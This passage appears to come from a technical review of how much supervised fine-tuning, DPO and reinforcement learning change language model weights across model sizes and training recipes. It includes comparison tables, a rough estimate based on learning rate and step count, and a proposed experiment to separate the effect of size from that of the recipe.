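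That condition may well be false. Leverage is a ratio, so it also rises if random changes affect a large model less. Ghosh and colleagues found that one recipe shifted the predictions of larger Llama 2 models less, which would be surprising if larger models were simply more sensitive to tuning. The leverage result also comes from only one run per setting.

The training recipe can matter as much as model size. Shiromani applied two DPO recipes, a plain one and the one used for the released model, to the same SFT version of OLMo 2 1B. For the same amount of weight change, the released model's recipe had 4.7 to 6.4 times the leverage of the plain one. Most of the gap came from combining a loss that adjusts for answer length with a larger batch size.

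### Different recipes at one size

Qi and colleagues measured nine SFT models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each against its base model:

| Base model | Purpose of SFT | Relative weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | math (RLHFlow) | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | general instructions | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | math (Eurus 2) | 2.4% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | math | 3.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | general instructions | 3.8% |
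| OLMo 2 7B | general instructions | 7.3% |
| MiMo 7B | reasoning | 18.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | reasoning | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 29.0% |

The largest change is 48 times the smallest, and the three reasoning models changed far more than the rest. The three general instruction models are closer to ordinary chat models, but their changes still differ by a factor of almost four.

In two comparisons, the tuned models started from the same base, so differences between base models can't explain the gaps. Two teams tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for math, and one changed the weights four times as much as the other. The reasoning SFT changed Qwen3-8B by 29.0%, while Altaf measured a change of 8.4% for Alibaba's own chat model from the same base.

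Reasoning training did not require a larger change in a smaller model. Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 19.2%, near the bottom of the range for the three larger reasoning models.

Wang compared official chat models from successive releases:

| Earlier release | Change | Later release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 14.0% | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 1 2B | 61.0% | Gemma 2 2B | 4.9% |
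| Llama 2 7B | 5.2% | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% |

Instruction tuning changed the later Mistral release 23 times less than the earlier one, though the two models are the same size. With the 1.6% from Wang's appendix for the later release, the drop is still almost ninefold. The earlier model's 14.0% is also much larger than the 3.8% in the previous table, where another team applied its own SFT to Mistral 7B v0.1. The two studies use different formulas, but Wang's tends to give lower values, so the choice of formula probably does not explain the gap.

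The 61% figure for Gemma 1 needs checking because the chat model may not come directly from the base model it was compared with. By the formula Wang appears to have used, two unrelated models with equal norms would score 71%, which is close to Gemma's score.

### Almost all of the change comes from SFT

OLMo 2 1B is typical in that SFT changed it a lot and later stages changed it very little. Qi and colleagues measured twelve later stages, in which DPO or reinforcement learning changed the weights by 0.03% to 0.7%. Each of these changes was at most about a sixth of the total change from the base model.

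Shiromani found the same pattern in Olmo 3 7B, where SFT changed the weights by 15% to 16%. For the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, Shiromani reports a change of 0.085%, about a fifth of Altaf's value. Shiromani's figure may be lower because it appears to be divided by the norm of the whole model, including the embeddings.

This makes it unlikely that more aggressive RLHF by Meta, one of Wang's explanations, caused the large changes in the Llama 3.2 models. None of the preference or reinforcement learning stages above produced a change close to 11% or 16%. More SFT, or a higher learning rate during SFT, is a more plausible cause.

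The size of the change also varies very little between runs that use the same starting model and recipe. Shiromani ran the published DPO recipe for OLMo 2 1B twice from the released SFT model, with a different data order each time. The weights changed by 0.0859% and 0.0855%, compared with 0.0852% in the released DPO model.

### Estimating the change from the learning rate and steps

A rough calculation shows why the recipe has so much influence. Altaf reports the settings and the size of the weight change for each training run, but not this calculation.

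With the Adam optimizer, a typical weight moves by about the learning rate at each step. If every step pointed in the same direction, the total distance would grow in proportion to the number of steps. If the directions were independent, many steps would cancel out and the distance would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. (Adam also averages recent gradients. This makes single steps smaller but neighboring steps more alike, and over a long run the two effects cancel.)

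Altaf's learning rate rises briefly, then falls to zero along a cosine curve. The average of its square is about 0.37 times the square of its peak, η. For T independent steps and N weights, the norm of the change is therefore:

‖ΔW‖ ≈ η × √(0.37 × T × N)

The attention and MLP matrices hold about 358 million weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 315 million in SmolLM2-360M. The peak learning rate was 0.00002, or 0.000005 for DPO.

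| Run | Steps | Estimated norm | Measured norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SFT | 1,840 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, code | 680 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, more code | 1,820 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Wikipedia | 1,910 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | 570 | 1.4 | 1.37 |
| SmolLM2-360M, SFT | 1,840 | 9.3 | 14.9 |
| SmolLM2-360M, code | 720 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| SmolLM2-360M, shuffled words | 2,090 | 9.9 | 20.8 |

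For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the estimate is within 5% for SFT, code and DPO, but 17% too low for Wikipedia. The norm would have been about 350 if all the steps of the SFT run had pointed the same way, so most of the movement during training evidently cancels out.

For SmolLM2-360M, the estimate is about a third too low for SFT and code, and less than half the measured value for shuffled words. The training steps in this model were probably less independent of each other. Repeated steps in the same few directions would explain both the longer distance and the unusually concentrated change from shuffled words.

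The formula does not depend on what the model learns, which is consistent with the equal norms of Altaf's DPO runs with real and half-swapped labels. It also suggests why DPO changes the weights so little. Altaf's DPO run used a quarter of the SFT run's learning rate and fewer than a third of its steps. The formula predicts a change 7.2 times smaller, and the measured change was 7.6 times smaller.

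The number format used in training can matter as much as the learning rate. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with and without an fp32 master copy of the weights. At the two lower learning rates, the weights moved 1.5 to 14 times as far with the master copy, because rounding erased fewer updates. If a developer used different formats for small and large models, that alone could look like an effect of model size.

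### What one recipe would do at different sizes

The estimate implies that a fixed recipe should change the weights of larger models by a larger proportion. With the same learning rate and number of steps, each weight typically moves by the same amount at any model size, but weights tend to be smaller in wider networks. If their typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, the relative change grows in proportion to that square root.

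Developers might lower the learning rate for larger models, which would reduce or reverse that rise. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested whether they should by tuning Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and Llama models from 1B to 8B on the same four datasets, with 5,000 examples from each. When they trained all the weights, the best learning rate was near 0.00003 across these sizes. For Qwen3, it seemed to be slightly lower in wider models, but the data were also consistent with no fall.

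Other researchers lower the learning rate much more for larger models. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which the rate halves each time the network's width doubles.

Qwen3-1.7B has a width of 2,048 and Qwen3-32B has a width of 5,120. With the same number of steps, the estimate gives:

| How the learning rate depends on width | Relative weight change at 32B compared with 1.7B |
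|---|---|
| constant | 58% larger |
| falls slightly, as in the best fit for Qwen3 | 23% larger |
| falls in proportion to width | 37% smaller |

The same base models could therefore show a rising or a falling trend, depending on a choice the developer makes. These figures depend on two assumptions, that pretrained weights shrink with width as random starting weights do and that steps are equally independent at every size. The SmolLM2 results show that the second assumption can fail.

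The released Qwen2.5 models are hard to explain on this basis. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a width of 1,536, compared with 896 for the 0.5B model, so the same recipe should change it about 1.3 times as much, but it changed 6.5 times less. To change so little, it would have needed about an eighth of the 0.5B model's learning rate or roughly one-seventieth of its steps. Alibaba's report gives a single set of settings for the whole family, so either the training differed between the two sizes or the estimate is badly wrong for one of them.

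### How recipes differ within a family

In several families, the training recipe is known to vary with size, as with the pruning in Llama 3.2 and the distillation in Gemma 2. Alibaba also used distillation to train the small Qwen3 chat models, and the smaller Llama 2 chat models learned from the 70B model's answers.

Learning from a larger model could increase the weight change. A small model would often give low probability to a larger model's answers, so it may have more to learn from them than from text closer to its own. The weights of the heavily distilled 1.5B reasoning model changed by 19.2%, which fits this idea. But its training answers were also long and specialized, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

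The length of the answers may have a separate effect. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for training all the weights was about twice as high for their longest examples as for their shortest. Reasoning examples tend to be very long, so developers who tune their learning rates carefully may choose higher ones for reasoning models, which would move the weights further even with the same number of steps.

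Developers rarely publish everything needed for the estimate. It requires both the learning rate and the number of steps, which depends partly on the batch size and on how many examples the developer packs into each training sequence. The recipes for most official chat models can't be reconstructed well enough to separate their effect from that of model size.

### An experiment that would separate size from recipe

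Researchers could separate the effects of training recipe and model size by tuning several base models from one family themselves. Qwen2.5 is a good choice because it has seven open sizes and the largest unexplained drop between two of them. Every model would train on the same instruction examples in the same order, with the same batch size and number of steps, and with fp32 master weights.

The learning rate needs more than one rule, since no single choice is neutral. Researchers could run each size three times:

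1. with the same learning rate for every model
2. with a learning rate that falls in proportion to width
3. with the rate that gives the lowest error on held-out examples at that size

Researchers would also vary the recipe at one small and one large size by changing the number of training steps and replacing the instruction examples with long reasoning answers. This would show whether size or recipe causes the larger differences, and whether a recipe has the same effect at both sizes. Two random seeds per setting would probably be enough, because Altaf's repeated SFT runs differed by only about 1%.

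To test whether larger models need smaller adjustments, researchers should save checkpoints throughout training and find the first one at each size that reaches a chosen score for following instructions. The relative weight change at that checkpoint is a better measure of how much adjustment the model needed than the change after the same number of steps at every size, which may be larger than necessary.

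Studies that compare model sizes should add random weight changes to each base model, equal in size to the changes from tuning. Without this baseline, a large model that tolerates noise well could look as if tuning had done little to it. Measuring the spectral norm alongside the Frobenius norm would show whether a relative weight change that falls as models grow reflects a weaker effect on activations or only the greater width of the matrices.

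Under the first learning-rate rule, the step-count estimate implies that the relative weight change should be about twice as large in Qwen2.5-7B as in Qwen2.5-0.5B, because the 7B model is four times as wide. In the released chat models, the 7B model's change is about a third of the 0.5B model's. Shiromani has already trained both sizes with one recipe, so comparing the total weight change in those runs after equal numbers of steps would be a quick first test.

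Tuning the 0.5B and 1.5B models with the same recipe would be just as informative. If both change by similar amounts, the 6.5-fold difference between the released models must come from how Alibaba tuned them. If the 0.5B model still changes several times as much, the cause is the base model's size or its pretraining. Researchers could tell these apart by tuning checkpoints of a single model from different points in its pretraining.
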